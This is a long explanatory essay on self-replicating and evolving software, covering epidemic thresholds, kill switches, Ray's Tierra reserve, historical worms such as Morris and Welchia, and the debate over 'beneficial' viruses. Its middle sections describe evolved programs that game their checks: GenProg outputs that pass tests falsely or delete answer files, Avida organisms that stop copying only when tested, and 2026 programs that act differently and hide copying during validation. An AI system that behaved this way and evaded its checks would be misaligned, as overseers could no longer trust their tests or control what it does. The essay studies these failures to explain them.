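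Kephart and White's equation also assumes that all machines have roughly the same number of contacts, but on real networks a few hubs have very many. Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani concluded in 2001 that the internet lacks an epidemic threshold, as Physics World's *Internet aids the spread of computer viruses* reports. Chakrabarti and colleagues derive a threshold for any given network, but hubs can make it very low. An infection dies out if the ratio of the infection rate per link to the removal rate is below 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, the table that records which machines are linked. This eigenvalue equals the number of links per machine if every machine has the same number, and can be much larger than the average number if a few machines have most of the links.

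In a network where one hub is linked to 100 machines that have no other links, the average is about two links per machine, so Kephart and White's rule puts the threshold at a ratio of about one half. The network's largest eigenvalue is 10 (the square root of 100), which puts the threshold at one tenth. An infection can persist at ratios well below one half because the hub infects the other machines and they keep reinfecting it. Anyone who estimates R from a typical machine could wrongly conclude that a replicator is safely below the threshold.

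### Evolution below the threshold

A population with R below 1 dies out if its members stay the same, but digital organisms change as they copy themselves. One of the copies made before the population dies out could be a mutant with R above 1. *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases* (Antia, Regoes and colleagues, 2003) stud
ies this possibility for diseases that pass from animals to people. Even when R is too low for an epidemic, a higher R means a longer chain of infections, which gives the germ more chances to adapt.

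An escaped organism with R = 0.4 leaves 0.67 descendants on average, while one with R = 0.9 leaves nine, so its lineage has 13.5 times as many chances for a useful mutation.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. In both columns, one new copy in 1,000 has a mutation of the right kind. In one column, a single such mutation raises R to 1.2, giving the mutant a 17% chance of lasting growth. In the other, two mutations must occur in sequence, and the first does not change R.

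| R of the escaped organism | Further copies, on average | Chance of lasting growth if one mutation is enough | Chance if it takes two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 13.5 million |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 375,000 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 in 670 | 1 in 74,000 |

When sustained spread takes two mutations, the organism with R = 0.9 is about 180 times as dangerous as the one with R = 0.4, although both would die out without mutation. An intermediate mutant that spread a little better than the original would raise the danger further. *Insights into the Evolution and Emergence of a Novel Infectious Disease* models such a case with three strains. The original hardly spreads between people, the intermediate one spreads somewhat but cannot sustain itself, and the last can cause a pandemic.

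Repeated escapes also increase the risk. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* simulates a germ that repeatedly enters the human population and usually dies out, until one introduction leads to an adapted strain. If one mutation is enough, a hundred separate escapes give the organism with R = 0.4 about a 1% chance of lasting growth, and the one with R = 0.9 about 14%. Occasional leaks from a sandbox are therefore a much bigger problem when the organisms inside are already close to the threshold.

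Medicine already uses a replicator meant to stay below the threshold, the live, weakened virus in the oral polio vaccine. The vaccine is useful because the virus is alive, but this also allows the virus to pass from one person to another and evolve. *A general framework for modelling the impact of co-infections on pathogen evolution* gives this vaccine as an example of one with R below 1 by design that can still evolve to spread better.

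The comparison holds only for organisms whose code tolerates mutation after they escape. Ordinary machine code mostly doesn't, and a mutation that breaks the program lowers R. If a translated organism were as brittle as an ordinary worm, the chance of a useful mutation might be far below one in 1,000, which would lower the figures in the table. A person who found a copy and improved it could still raise R above the threshold in one step.

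### Isolation and the kill switch

Keepers cannot always avoid all this by never letting the organisms out, as Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues (2011) explain in *Evolution of Things*. They propose evolving physical objects, such as robots and bacteria, in the real world, and they want individuals to reproduce without a central program controlling them. The population can then grow or shrink by itself. They warn of "runaway evolution", meaning uncontrolled population growth, perhaps with new and unwanted features.

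Experimenters could work in secure, isolated laboratories, as people do with dangerous germs, but Eiben and colleagues point out that isolation "might disable the whole application" if the individuals are supposed to live among people. Their examples are robot companions, organisms that eat waste, and medical nano-robots inside the human body. Ray's network agents would also have no work to do if they could not reach the network.

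Useful applications may also need fast evolution. Eiben and colleagues say that medical nano-robots should adapt to a patient's body within a few hours, which requires short reproductive cycles, large improvements per generation, or both. They treat this as a matter of performance, but a population that adapts quickly to a patient could presumably also adapt quickly to conditions its keepers did not intend.

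For applications that would not work in isolation, they call for a kill switch that lets human supervisors shut the system down when they think it necessary. They also want a "freeze switch" that would stop further evolution, without killing the system, once the individuals have the required properties. Freezing would prevent the mutations described above, but a population with R already above 1 could keep growing because its members could still make unchanged copies of themselves.

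A kill switch has to remove nearly every copy at once or keep removing copies over time. Suppose 10,000 copies exist with R at 1.2, and the switch removes 99% of them. The chance that the remaining 100 all die out by luck is about one in 80 million. If they grow at 1% a day, they will number 10,000 again in about fifteen months. A lasting increase in removal works better. If people delete 10% of the copies each day instead of 5%, R falls from 1.2 to 0.6, and the population dies out even though no single sweep finds every copy.

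In March 1992, a virus scare acted something like an incomplete kill switch. White and colleagues describe how news reports predicted that the Michelangelo virus, which was set to overwrite parts of hard disks on 6 March, would wipe out huge numbers of computers. People rushed to buy anti-virus software, and in the two weeks before that date they found unprecedented numbers of viruses of all kinds. Incidents were rarer for a few months afterwards, then increased again. The predicted disaster did not happen, mainly because Michelangelo had never been very common.

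Kephart and White's 1993 paper proposes a more targeted remedy, which they call a "kill signal". When someone finds an infected machine, the machines it has contact with are checked next. This raises the removal rate where infections are most likely, and it may explain why the researchers found so few infected machines in well-protected businesses.

A switch that relies on the organism's own code could be lost, just as Askenazi's organisms lost their self-destruct routine. A more reliable switch would act from outside the organism, for instance by cutting off something that every copy needs and cannot make.

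### Control and creativity

Keepers might prefer to shape what evolves so that they never have to use the switch. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, doubt that this is easy. They discuss open-ended search processes such as Tierra, which continually produce new and different things instead of working towards one stated goal. Such a search is attractive because it finds solutions nobody thought of, which also means nobody can be sure what it will produce.

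In one metaphor, two societies want to develop a particular technology. In the first, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the second, a central agency decides what they work on and restricts what they tell each other. The free society may discover better weapons along the way, and the controlled one may discover very little. The metaphor doesn't prove that every system of innovation has this problem, but it suggests that keepers who narrow the search to make it safe may also lose the useful work they wanted from it.

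Part of the problem is that the keepers control the results only indirectly. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what the experimenter wants from what the system rewards. Biological evolution rewards survival and reproduction, and human intelligence arose as one of many ways of achieving them. Creatures that can learn also acquire aims of their own, which may differ from both what the experimenter wants and what the system rewards. People, for example, want sex but use birth control to avoid reproducing. In an evolving population of network agents, the keeper might want good price comparisons, the system might reward copying, and the agents might pursue something else that accompanied copying in the past.

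Ecoffet and colleagues find the evidence from living things mixed. People turned wolves into dogs, and breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But "killer bees" resulted from an attempt to increase honey production, and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without affecting the problem they were supposed to solve. Breeders controlled when the tame foxes reproduced, while the bees and toads reproduced on their own. This fits the argument about useful digital organisms fairly well, though four examples are limited evidence.

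Ecoffet and colleagues expect open-ended search to run in simulations for now, because running it in the real world costs too much. They think many of the near-term risks will come from moving the results into a world that differs from the simulation. This difference may help containment, because an organism that fails at its job on a real computer would probably also fail to spread there. But keepers who want it to do the job will work to remove the difference.

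They also suggest an experiment that could test whether useful abilities do come with dangerous ones. In what they call selective discovery, the search has to find good solutions in wanted categories without ever producing a high-scoring one in unwanted categories. With digital organisms, skill at comparing prices could be a wanted category and skill at spreading between computers an unwanted one. If breeders could reliably get the first without the second, the argument would be much weaker. They don't carry out the experiment in the paper, and they say they can offer few confident recommendations.

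### Where the argument fails

Much useful work produces a result that does nothing by itself. Eiben and colleagues mention a vibration-resistant satellite boom. Engineers evolved its design inside a computer and built the boom only after the evolution had finished. The boom cannot copy itself, and neither could the candidate designs, which were copied by the surrounding program. Such work doesn't require digital organisms in the sense used here, let alone ones with network access.

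Digital organisms can also produce inert results. For example, Ray discovered that a Tierran organism had unrolled its copying loop, and a programmer could use that technique in an ordinary program without taking the organism out of Tierra. But someone has to understand the result well enough to extract it. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that open-ended search may invent designs that would take an inordinate effort to understand, and they compare understanding them to neuroscience, which has yet to reverse-engineer the brain. If nobody can extract the idea, the only way to use it is to run the organism.

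Other tasks need a running program, but not one that acts on other machines. A program that sorts photographs on one computer, for example, only needs to read them and record their categories. Ray's reserve would have been a poor place to breed it, as he said himself, but a keeper could breed it in a closed simulation stocked with photographs. Selection would then favour skill at recognising pictures, and the organism would be close to helpless if it escaped. Useful work and survival outside therefore call on the same abilities mainly when the work involves acting on other people's systems, as it did for Ray's network agents.

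The argument can also mislead people about which programs are dangerous, because R measures how well a program spreads, not how much harm it does. In 1992 the most common virus was Stoned, which sometimes displayed the message "Your PC is now Stoned!" It turned up about three times as often as Michelangelo, which could destroy the data on a hard disk.

A program that never copies itself has an R of zero, but it can still do damage if its owner lets it delete files or spend money. An organism can also cause trouble without escaping, as the Tierra team learned when their organisms' messages overloaded real networks. The access an owner grants a useful agent may be a greater risk than anything the agent could do after an escape.

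## Breeding useful programs and removing their ability to copy

*Harvest Time* describes how, under Ray's plan, people would turn a wild organism into a product. They would observe it in the reserve, capture it, breed it in isolation, edit its code, sterilise it, stop it from mutating, translate it into native code and then sell it.

### From the reserve to the customer

Digital naturalists would study the reserve the way Ray had studied rain forests for twenty years, and would occasionally notice a program doing something useful. Observation can show how an organism spreads before anyone removes it from the reserve, but it doesn't restrict the organism, and the naturalists may miss its rare behaviors.

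They would then capture a few individuals and take them to a laboratory. If the laboratory has no network connection, the captured organisms can't send copies outside it, but they can still copy themselves inside. Their relatives in the reserve continue as before.

On Ray's farms, people would decide which organisms reproduce, so an organism could no longer leave descendants just by being good at spreading. Ray wanted breeders to improve the useful process while "diminishing unruly wild behavior". But an organism that copies itself may also reproduce without the breeder's approval, and selection favours any that do.

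Ray admitted that some organisms would be easier to domesticate than others. He wrote that alligators can't be domesticated, but people can still ranch them for their hides. The digital equivalent would be to copy a technique from a wild organism, such as Tierra's unrolled loop, and keep the organism itself contained.

Breeders could also edit the code, inserting instructions of their own or from other organisms. In principle, an editor can remove a dangerous routine in one step, but in evolved code it can be mixed with useful instructions. McKinley, Cheng, Ofria and colleagues (2008), in *Harnessing Digital Evolution*, print a program that evolved in Avida to find the largest of many numbers scattered through its population and pass it on. Of its 85 instructions, 11 do this job, 22 copy the program, one does both and 51 have no effect. Some message-sending instructions sit between copying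 instructions in the same loop, so deleting the loop would also stop the messages. The program also doesn't reproduce until it receives a number larger than its own, so a keeper who tested it alone could wrongly conclude that it was sterile.

Ray thought organisms that were ready for customers would probably need to be "neutered". A program that cannot copy itself cannot spread or evolve, but it can still misuse any access its owner gives it.

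The customer's system would also lack the mutations that the reserve imposes on its organisms, so a random change could not restore a program's ability to copy, though someone could still restore it deliberately.

Translating organisms into native code adds danger because it removes the protection of the virtual machine, but it is practical. McKinley and colleagues built a tool that converts Avida organisms into C code to run on sensors and mobile robots. They also describe two alternatives that leave the organisms in Avida. A person can watch what evolved and write a program that does the same, or the organisms can evolve to produce software designs, which ordinary tools then turn into code.

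Ray expected private companies to do this work and sell the results. A company would have a commercial reason to keep its product sterile, since a customer whose program reproduces doesn't need to buy a second one. But the company wouldn't control the machines its customers run the program on. Ray also considered the organisms in the reserve essentially public domain, so anyone could obtain a fertile relative of the product.

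Two years later, Ray (1997) described the procedure again in *Reaping the Harvest*. He kept observation, capture, breeding and editing but left out sterilisation, native code, sale and the end of mutation. The later text is shorter, so the omissions may not mean that he had changed his mind.

### Checking performance instead of code

People often asked Ray how to validate evolved code. He compared it to raising a puppy as a guard dog. The owner can't verify the dog's neural circuitry or genes, but can tell whether it barks at strangers and is friendly to the family. Ray concluded that people likewise don't need to verify an evolved program's code as long as they check its performance. He limited the claim to fuzzy problems such as pattern recognition, and thought evolution was unsuitable for accounting software or anything else that needs precise calculation.

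This is reasonable if the check covers everything the customer cares about. Lehman and colleagues report several checks that did not, all from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them. To repair a sorting program, researchers tested whether its output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the test did not count as out of order. Another test compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, after which it and all its competitors received perfect scores. When researchers limited processor time, programs evolved that slept forever. The researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by improving the tests or forbidding certain behaviour, but only after someone noticed that the high scores were false.

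Charles Ofria had more trouble with a test in Avida. He was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates and wanted to keep them from evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, put the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent.

Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Organisms in Avida receive numbers as inputs for their tasks, and Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same ones. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers. They seemed not to reproduce in the test, so the system kept them, and they copied themselves faster than before in the main environment. They did not need to understand the test, because the system deleted the fast copiers that copied fast during it and left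 those that happened to stop.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but speeds still rose because organisms now randomly varied whether they performed the tasks that earned them extra running time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and the survivors went on to reproduce faster. The fix that finally worked tracked copying speeds along each line of descent, without a separate test, and removed any organism that would otherwise have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

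This works in Avida because the system can observe every organism all the time, whereas a seller can't watch every customer's computer. Testing for sterility before the sale is also harder than testing for usefulness. A few trials can show that a program is useful, but a program that copies itself in one run out of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of not copying itself in 100 test runs.

Ofria's organisms adapted to the test because the survivors had offspring, which the system tested in turn. The order of Ray's steps helps avoid this. If keepers sterilise and test a program only after breeding is over, a program that passes by luck has no descendants that could get better at passing. Keepers who test for copying during breeding, and breed from whatever passes, would repeat Ofria's experiment.

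### Rewarding programs that also copy themselves

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, from July 2026, describes a system that, unlike Ray's reserve, rewards useful work from the start. The system begins with 524,288 programs, each made of 32 random bytes, in the Z80 processor's instruction set. The team divided the programs among 32 grids, or niches, and gave each niche a polynomial to calculate, such as 2n or n² + n.

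In every round, each program has a 1 in 64 chance that a random byte replaces one of its own. The system then picks pairs of programs and tests the first of each pair by running it alone on three different inputs between 0 and 15. This test is called validation. The result determines how likely the two programs are to interact:

chance of interacting = 1 − 0.3 × k/512 if the program passes, and 0.3 if it fails

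Here k is the average number of instructions the program executed in the test, and 512 is the maximum. A program that passes in 55 instructions has a 97% chance, and one that uses all 512 has a 70% chance.

Programs interact as they do in the BFF soup, which has no built-in copying, so a program that solves its problem but can't copy itself gains nothing from the extra chances.

The first of the paper's four findings is that both abilities evolved together in the same programs. Over a million rounds, most runs solved the 18 linear problems. About 50% to 60% solved any given quadratic problem, and 3.8% to 7% solved any given cubic one.

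The earliest successful replicators needed all 32 of their bytes to copy themselves, so the number of solved problems fell as they spread. Later replicators used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. The team's standard example needs only four bytes for copying, which leaves 28 for calculation. These compact replicators also took over in runs without problems to solve. They took over more slowly in those runs, even though every program was free to interact every time.

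The team then disabled the block-copying instruction and two of its relatives. Programs evolved a loop around a remaining instruction that copies one byte at a time. This method consistently took over when the programs had problems to solve, but without problems the change was still incomplete after ten million rounds. Blocking one way of copying may therefore just select for another, and here the reward for useful work sped up the replacement.

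Third, programs ran for less time when the team penalized running time more heavily. The team tried eight penalty levels with 100 runs each, and the rank correlation between penalty and running time was −0.61. Most of the reduction came from programs that stopped as soon as they had the answer.

Fourth, solving the harder problems required contact between niches. A program's partner was normally a neighbour, but in 5% of cases it could come from any niche. Without this contact, programs solved nothing beyond linear problems, and they did worse when the share was 50% than when it was 5%. Even when the team devoted all 524,288 programs to one problem at a time, the programs solved at most 15 of the simplest problems. Solutions to hard problems mostly descended from solutions to particular easier ones. Programs did markedly better on quadratic and cubic problems when the team set problems in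 an order based on this ancestry than when it went from easy to hard.

### Programs that behave differently during validation

Some programs in the 2026 experiments also evolved to behave differently when the system was testing them. One of the processor's registers, a small store for a single number, holds the input during validation and always holds zero during an interaction. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to halt early only if this register held a nonzero number.

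In other lineages, programs skipped the copying step during validation. Copying is useless there, because the copy can only go into an empty block of memory that the system later discards, and it takes 32 to 46 steps. By the formula above, skipping it raises a program's chance of interacting by only two or three percentage points, but that was evidently enough for selection to favor it. Nobody was checking for copying or penalizing it, so the programs came to hide it only because skipping it saved time.

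A keeper who watched for copying during validation would mostly have missed it in these programs. One of the 16 possible inputs is zero, which the program cannot distinguish from an interaction. Each validation uses three different inputs, so about 19% of validations include zero.

Reading the code might not have helped much either. In two of the paper's examples, the same bytes are harmless data on one path through the program and the copying instruction on another. Checking code, which Ray thought unnecessary, would therefore require following each path, not just searching for a known instruction.

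### Evolution in which the experimenter does the copying

Keepers can avoid sterilisation if the programs never copy themselves. In a genetic algorithm, the individuals are strings of bits that represent possible solutions to a problem. The surrounding software scores them, copies the better ones, and alters or combines the copies. Genetic programming does the same with computer programs. Similarly, in current evolutionary search with language models, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the model proposes changes to a program, and separate software runs the candidates, scores them and decides which ones to build on.

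The 2026 team tested this alternative in one version of its own system, which overwrote the second program of each interacting pair with an exact copy of the first. The share of runs that solved quadratic problems rose from 50–60% to more than 96% on average, and the share that solved cubic problems rose from 3.8–7% to 21–30.8%. Programs could use all 32 bytes for calculation, and the copies contained no errors. For n + 1, the example program with built-in copying took three steps, while the self-copying one took 15. The self-copying populations reached each solution by more varied routes, but the team does not claim that this helped them solve more problems.

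So if people can state the problem and score the answers, experimenter-run copying seems to provide the benefits without any self-copying program, and in this comparison it provided more of them. It doesn't prevent programs from cheating on tests. GenProg also uses experimenter-run copying, and the program that deleted the files with the answers did damage even though it couldn't reproduce. The case also suggests that self-copying could return if candidates can write to the files that list which programs the software will copy next, because selection will then favour any that add themselves to the list.

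Ray knew about these methods but wanted to give evolution more freedom. He wrote in 1997 that the genetic algorithm is the extreme of total control and makes "minimal use of evolution's creative potential". In *Digital Evolution* (1996), he explained that his own approach was to give up control deliberately, so that evolution could work more as it had on Earth.

Ray compares software with crops. People know how to breed poor wild corn into high-yield corn, but not how to breed algae into corn. Somebody who knew only algae could not imagine corn, and even somebody who knew all about corn would not know which algae to select. In the proposal, Ray imagines biologists with full descriptions of rice, corn and pigs who reach a planet just as complex life is about to appear. He doubts that they could speed up the evolution of any of these, and thinks their interference would probably hold back the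 diversity they wanted. He concludes that people should let evolution invent kinds of software that nobody has thought of, and breed them afterwards.

The 2026 results partly support Ray. Putting the whole population to work on one hard problem failed, and even ranking the problems from easy to hard was a poor guide to the route to a solution. But populations copied by the system also benefited from contact between niches, so the useful stepping stones did not depend on self-copying. The experiment can't settle Ray's main claim, because people chose all 32 problems in advance. His network tests let evolution run without a stated goal, but they added only one new type of cell.

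Searches run by experimenters can also find surprising solutions to the problems they set. Lehman and colleagues mention an evolved lens system that performed twice as well as designs another method had identified as probably the best, although one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Ray's case for wild replicators therefore depends on a kind of invention that his own replicators have not yet produced.

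### How sterility could fail

A program can be made sterile by changing its code or the machine it runs on. If the customer's version of Tierra lacked the "divide" instruction, no organism on it could produce a working daughter, whatever its code contained. Translating the program into native code loses this safeguard, so the seller has to rely on having removed the right parts of the program.

Mutation may undo a small change that removes a program's ability to copy. Suppose a keeper sterilises one of the four-byte copiers in the 2026 system by changing a single byte. One program in 64 mutates per round, the mutation hits that byte one time in 32, and it restores the right value one time in 256, so the chance of reversal is 1 in 524,288 per round. The population is also 524,288 programs, so on average one program per round would regain the ability to copy. Ray's rule against mutation prevents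 this, and changing all four bytes would make it far less likely.

A user could also restore the ability to copy on purpose, perhaps to avoid paying for more copies or to see what happens. If the organism still ran on Tierra, the user could take the missing code from working examples in the public reserve. A product in native code would need new copying code, which a competent programmer could write. Sterilisation makes an accident less likely but can't do much to stop someone who restores copying deliberately.

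A program that cannot copy itself may still be copied by other programs. Cutting the copying procedure out of Tierra's ancestor would produce something much like the 45-instruction parasite, which reproduces by using a nearby host's copying procedure. A sterilised organism should therefore not share memory with fertile ones. McKinley and colleagues note that each program in Avida has its own address space, which should prevent it from using another program's copying procedure. On an ordinary computer, backup software copies sterile programs every day, but the copies do nothing until somebody or something runs them.

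Sterilisation is least convincing for a program with general skills. A simple organism copies itself with particular instructions, which a keeper can find and remove. A program that can save files, send them to other machines and start programs there has everything it needs to copy itself, even if none of its code was written for that purpose. Removing those abilities would make it unsuitable for many jobs, so its keepers would have to restrict what it may do on each machine. An agent that compares prices could work without permission to start programs on other machines, but an agent that installs software on a company's computers would need it.

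## Self-replicating software proposed for useful work

About ten years before Ray first ran Tierra, John Shoch and Jon Hupp, two engineers at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto (PARC), wrote programs that installed themselves on their colleagues' computers, with the colleagues' cooperation. More than 100 Alto computers shared a network at PARC, and many stood idle at night. In *The "Worm" Programs* (1982), Shoch and Hupp explained that they began to think of the network as a single idle machine with 100 processors. They called their programs worms, after the "tapeworm" that moves through a computer network in John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider*. The worms copied themselves but had no mechanism for evolving, so they were replicators and not digital organisms.

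### How a worm kept its size

A worm consisted of segments, each running on a different computer, and every segment stored the number of segments there should be. The segments regularly sent each other their status. If one stopped reporting, the others removed it from their lists and made one of the remaining segments responsible for replacing it. That segment queried computers one at a time and copied itself to the first that replied that it was idle.

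A worm could load onto an Alto computer only if the Alto accepted the request, since nothing on the network could take over a computer running another program. A user who wanted a computer back only had to restart it. Cox (2008) notes in *Worms and Distributed Computations* that the Alto had memory for just one program at a time, so a worm could not slow down somebody's work by running alongside it. The worms also contained no code for using a computer's own disk drive, because a user might have left a disk in it.

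Tierra's organisms copy themselves whenever they can, whereas a worm that had all its segments copied itself only to replace a lost one. Most worms needed only three or four segments to survive the loss of one. Large worms were awkward because every segment sent messages to every other. Four segments exchange 12 messages per round, and 100 would exchange 9,900.

This rule works only if the segments can detect which of the others are still running. Suppose a worm has two segments and somebody disconnects the cable between them. Each segment treats the other as stopped and starts a replacement. When the cable is reconnected, the network has four segments instead of two.

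### The night the worm ran out of control

Early in the project, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight. The next morning they found dozens of crashed computers. If somebody restarted one, the worm soon found it, loaded itself and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy had been corrupted on its way between computers and could no longer start properly, so the worm never reached its full size and kept looking for more computers. Some of the computers it might have been running on were in locked rooms.

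Shoch and Hupp had worried about something like this and had built in an emergency stop. They sent a special message over the network that stopped every segment of the worm. But about 100 computers stayed down until someone restarted each one in person, because a crashed Alto could not be restarted over the network.

The stop message worked because the surviving segments still responded to it, which an evolving population might not do. Shoch and Hupp later added a separate program, the "worm watcher", which monitored the network and could shrink a worm or shut it down if it grew too large. They also made segments destroy themselves if they kept having trouble receiving messages from the others.

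Bontchev writes in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* that worms often got out of control overnight and that this forced the two researchers to stop. Their paper describes one such night in detail and reports that, after the initial tests, the worms ran flawlessly until somebody deliberately stopped them. Some ran for weeks, and one ran for over a month.

The worms did modest work. One displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building. Another was an alarm clock that telephoned people at the time they had requested, and each of its segments held the full list of calls so that none would be lost if a computer failed. A third recruited computers to draw the frames of an animation in parallel. The most practical one loaded a test program onto up to 120 computers to find faulty network connections between pairs of them. Copying helped set up this test but would have disturbed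 it once it was running, so Shoch and Hupp switched off the worm's self-repair during the test.

### What copying was supposed to add

Fred Cohen, who gave computer viruses their first formal definition as a graduate student in the early 1980s, became the best-known advocate of useful ones. His early work suggested a compression virus that would attach itself to programs, shrink them to save disk space, and expand them whenever somebody ran them. He later described a "maintenance virus" that would spread through a network and do chores such as deleting temporary files. It would enter only computers where the administrator had placed a particular file to allow it in, and copies that did too little work would be killed automatically.

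In one of Cohen's experiments, the maintenance programs also evolved, making them digital organisms that did useful work. Dibbell (1995) reports in *Viruses Are Good for You*, a *Wired* magazine article, that the programs randomly varied how they searched for unwanted files, and that the variants that wasted the least computing power survived.

IT World Canada's *Viruses* describes Cohen's larger vision as programs that would outlast the computers they ran on, so that "the hardware would run on the software." Most computers are idle most of the time, and programs that could copy themselves would find that unused capacity and apply it to very large problems. Cohen also proposed sending copies of a program to the many databases it had to consult, instead of running everything from one central master. Dibbell found him experimenting with a database searched by self-reproducing programs.

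Dibbell's version of the idea was the most ambitious. He expected all the world's computers to join into one network, too large and decentralised for anyone to manage centrally. He argued that this network would be an ecology and would need ecological management by programs that roam and reproduce. His account included Ray's reserve and Telescript, a commercial system whose agents were to travel between computers and buy or sell things for their owners. Telescript severely restricted its agents' ability to copy themselves. Like Tierra's organisms, they could run only inside an interpreter that somebody had installed on each computer.

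Advocates therefore expected that a program that copied itself could reach computers nobody had listed or visited. They also expected it to repair itself by replacing lost parts, as the alarm clock did, and to need no central operator whose failure could stop everything.

Dibbell also thought that self-copying programs would fill the network whether people wanted them or not, so it would be better to cultivate useful ones. Chris Langton told him that people would just have to live with computer viruses. This is a reason to study replicators and prepare for them, but a weak reason to release more unless the useful ones would displace the harmful ones. Danny Hillis, whose company had supported Ray's work, doubted that enough computer owners would cooperate. He expected them to be reluctant to give even idle computing time to programs that served no immediate purpose but their own.

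### Consent, waste and faults that nobody can recall

Bontchev, a virus researcher at the University of Hamburg, asked the members of an electronic forum why they thought "beneficial" viruses were a bad idea, and sorted their answers into twelve objections. Several concern consent. A virus changes other people's programs and data without permission, which many countries forbid, and its author cannot predict which computers it will reach. Some virus writers came to agree, including one known as Hellraiser, whom Dibbell profiles. He started by writing destructive viruses, then decided to write only harmless ones, and finally gave up because he thought it wrong to put even those on other people's systems.

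A virus could ask for permission before infecting a program, but Bontchev points out that the request itself can do harm. He imagines a hospital computer that controls life-critical equipment and urgently has to run a program. The virus stops the computer to ask for permission, and nobody is there to answer.

Replicators also waste resources. A virus that attaches itself to every program on a disk stores the same code hundreds of times when one copy would do. Every copy also contains the same faults. Users of an ordinary program can install a corrected version, but a virus writer does not know where the copies are. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, writes that even viruses meant to be harmless cause significant damage through faults and unexpected interactions. He compares experiments with them to experiments with smallpox or anthrax, and warns that "self-reproducing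 code is easier to write than to control."

Bontchev gives an example of the indirect damage. A lawyer with poor eyesight used software that displayed his documents in large type. When his computer caught a relatively harmless virus, the software's maker refused to help him until he had removed the virus and reinstalled the program from clean originals.

An attacker could add harmful code to a helpful virus, which would then spread that code by itself. With an ordinary program, the attacker would still have to get people to install the altered version. Bontchev thought Cohen's maintenance virus would be easy to misuse in this way because it included nothing to prove that it was the genuine version.

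Neither critic rejected all self-copying software. Bontchev said a worm would be acceptable if it changed no other programs, went only where an administrator had sent it a signed invitation, proved its identity on arrival, and obeyed signed orders to stop. Spafford saw possible value in "liveware", developed by Harold Thimbleby and his colleagues, which carries information between computers but announces itself and asks permission before acting.

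These safeguards make a replicator acceptable by making it worse at replicating. The idea of helpful worms came back in 2008, amid rumours that Microsoft was working on them, which the company tried to dispel. WeLiveSecurity's *worms and leeches* (2008) called the idea an old wheel reinvented. In *Benevolent Worms*, Schneier argued that good software distribution gives users a choice and lets them uninstall the program, while a good worm runs without consent and keeps going until somebody halts it. Changes that improve one therefore make the other worse. Waiting for invitations, for example, limits a worm's reproduction number, R, because the worm can spread only as fast as people invite it.

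### The Morris worm and Welchia

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet on 2 November 1988. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in the network's security, not to do useful work, and he intended the worm to spread widely without attracting attention. It contained no instructions to destroy anything. Morris had included a check to keep too many copies from running on the same computer, but he misjudged it badly, and copies piled up until the computers became too slow to use.

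Spafford writes that the worm replicated on thousands of machines. The usual rough estimate is 6,000, about a tenth of the internet at the time. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but it had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late to help most people. A court later sentenced Morris to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

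The Xerox and Morris worms failed in similar ways, both trying to copy themselves far more often than their programmers expected. But Shoch and Hupp ran the Xerox worm on a network inside one organisation and could stop it with a message that every segment obeyed. To stop his worm, Morris had to persuade thousands of strangers to act, over the network it had overloaded.

Welchia, which appeared in August 2003, is closer to what the advocates wanted. A week earlier, a worm called Blaster had begun to spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already released a patch for. Welchia entered computers without permission and tried to remove Blaster and install the patch. Its unknown author also programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

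People had already set one program against another. Shoch and Hupp mention a program of the early 1970s called Creeper, which moved between computers on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. One version sometimes copied itself, and another program, called Reaper, travelled the network looking for copies of Creeper to shut down. By the 1990s people had also written several viruses that removed other viruses. Bontchev found that using a virus this way broke ten of his twelve conditions, and that users considered these programs as unwelcome as the ones they removed.

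Welchia removed Blaster from some computers and repaired the fault on some, but it produced so much traffic while searching for more computers that it overwhelmed networks. It disrupted check-in at Air Canada, and in September it forced the US State Department to shut down a system for checking visa applicants. For organisations whose networks stopped working, Welchia could be as much trouble as Blaster. Its expiry date did little to limit the damage, most of which occurred in the first weeks.

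Welchia could help mainly on computers whose owners had not installed Microsoft's patch, since careful owners could install it themselves. The argument from reach is strongest for these unpatched computers, but their owners had not agreed to the worm. Some may have had reasons for waiting, such as testing the patch on important systems first. The extra reach came from ignoring the owners' choices, so a version of Welchia that waited for permission would have lost most of it.

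### Whether the program needs to copy itself

One of Bontchev's twelve objections is that a program that does not copy itself can do any job a helpful virus can do. If so, copying adds only risk. This objection would matter even if engineers solved every problem of consent and control.

He tests this on real programs. Somebody built Cohen's compression virus, under the name Cruncher, but an ordinary compression program can do the same work with only one copy. Compressing the whole disk works better still. Another virus encrypted people's disks to protect their privacy. It was so slow when it spread automatically that the only practical way to use it was to turn the spreading off, which left an ordinary encryption program.

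Cohen's maintenance virus is little better. Computers on a network normally delete their own temporary files on a schedule, so the work is already spread across the machines. Sending programs from one computer to another to delete these files only adds the work of copying the programs.

Cohen replied that people already used self-copying software but refused to call it that. In *is there a case for viruses*, he says that much of the new technology for updating networks is really virus technology. In *Interview with Fred Cohen*, he complains that many people in computer security blackballed him because he would not renounce benevolent viruses, and that some of them found it easier to get research grants by attacking new ideas.

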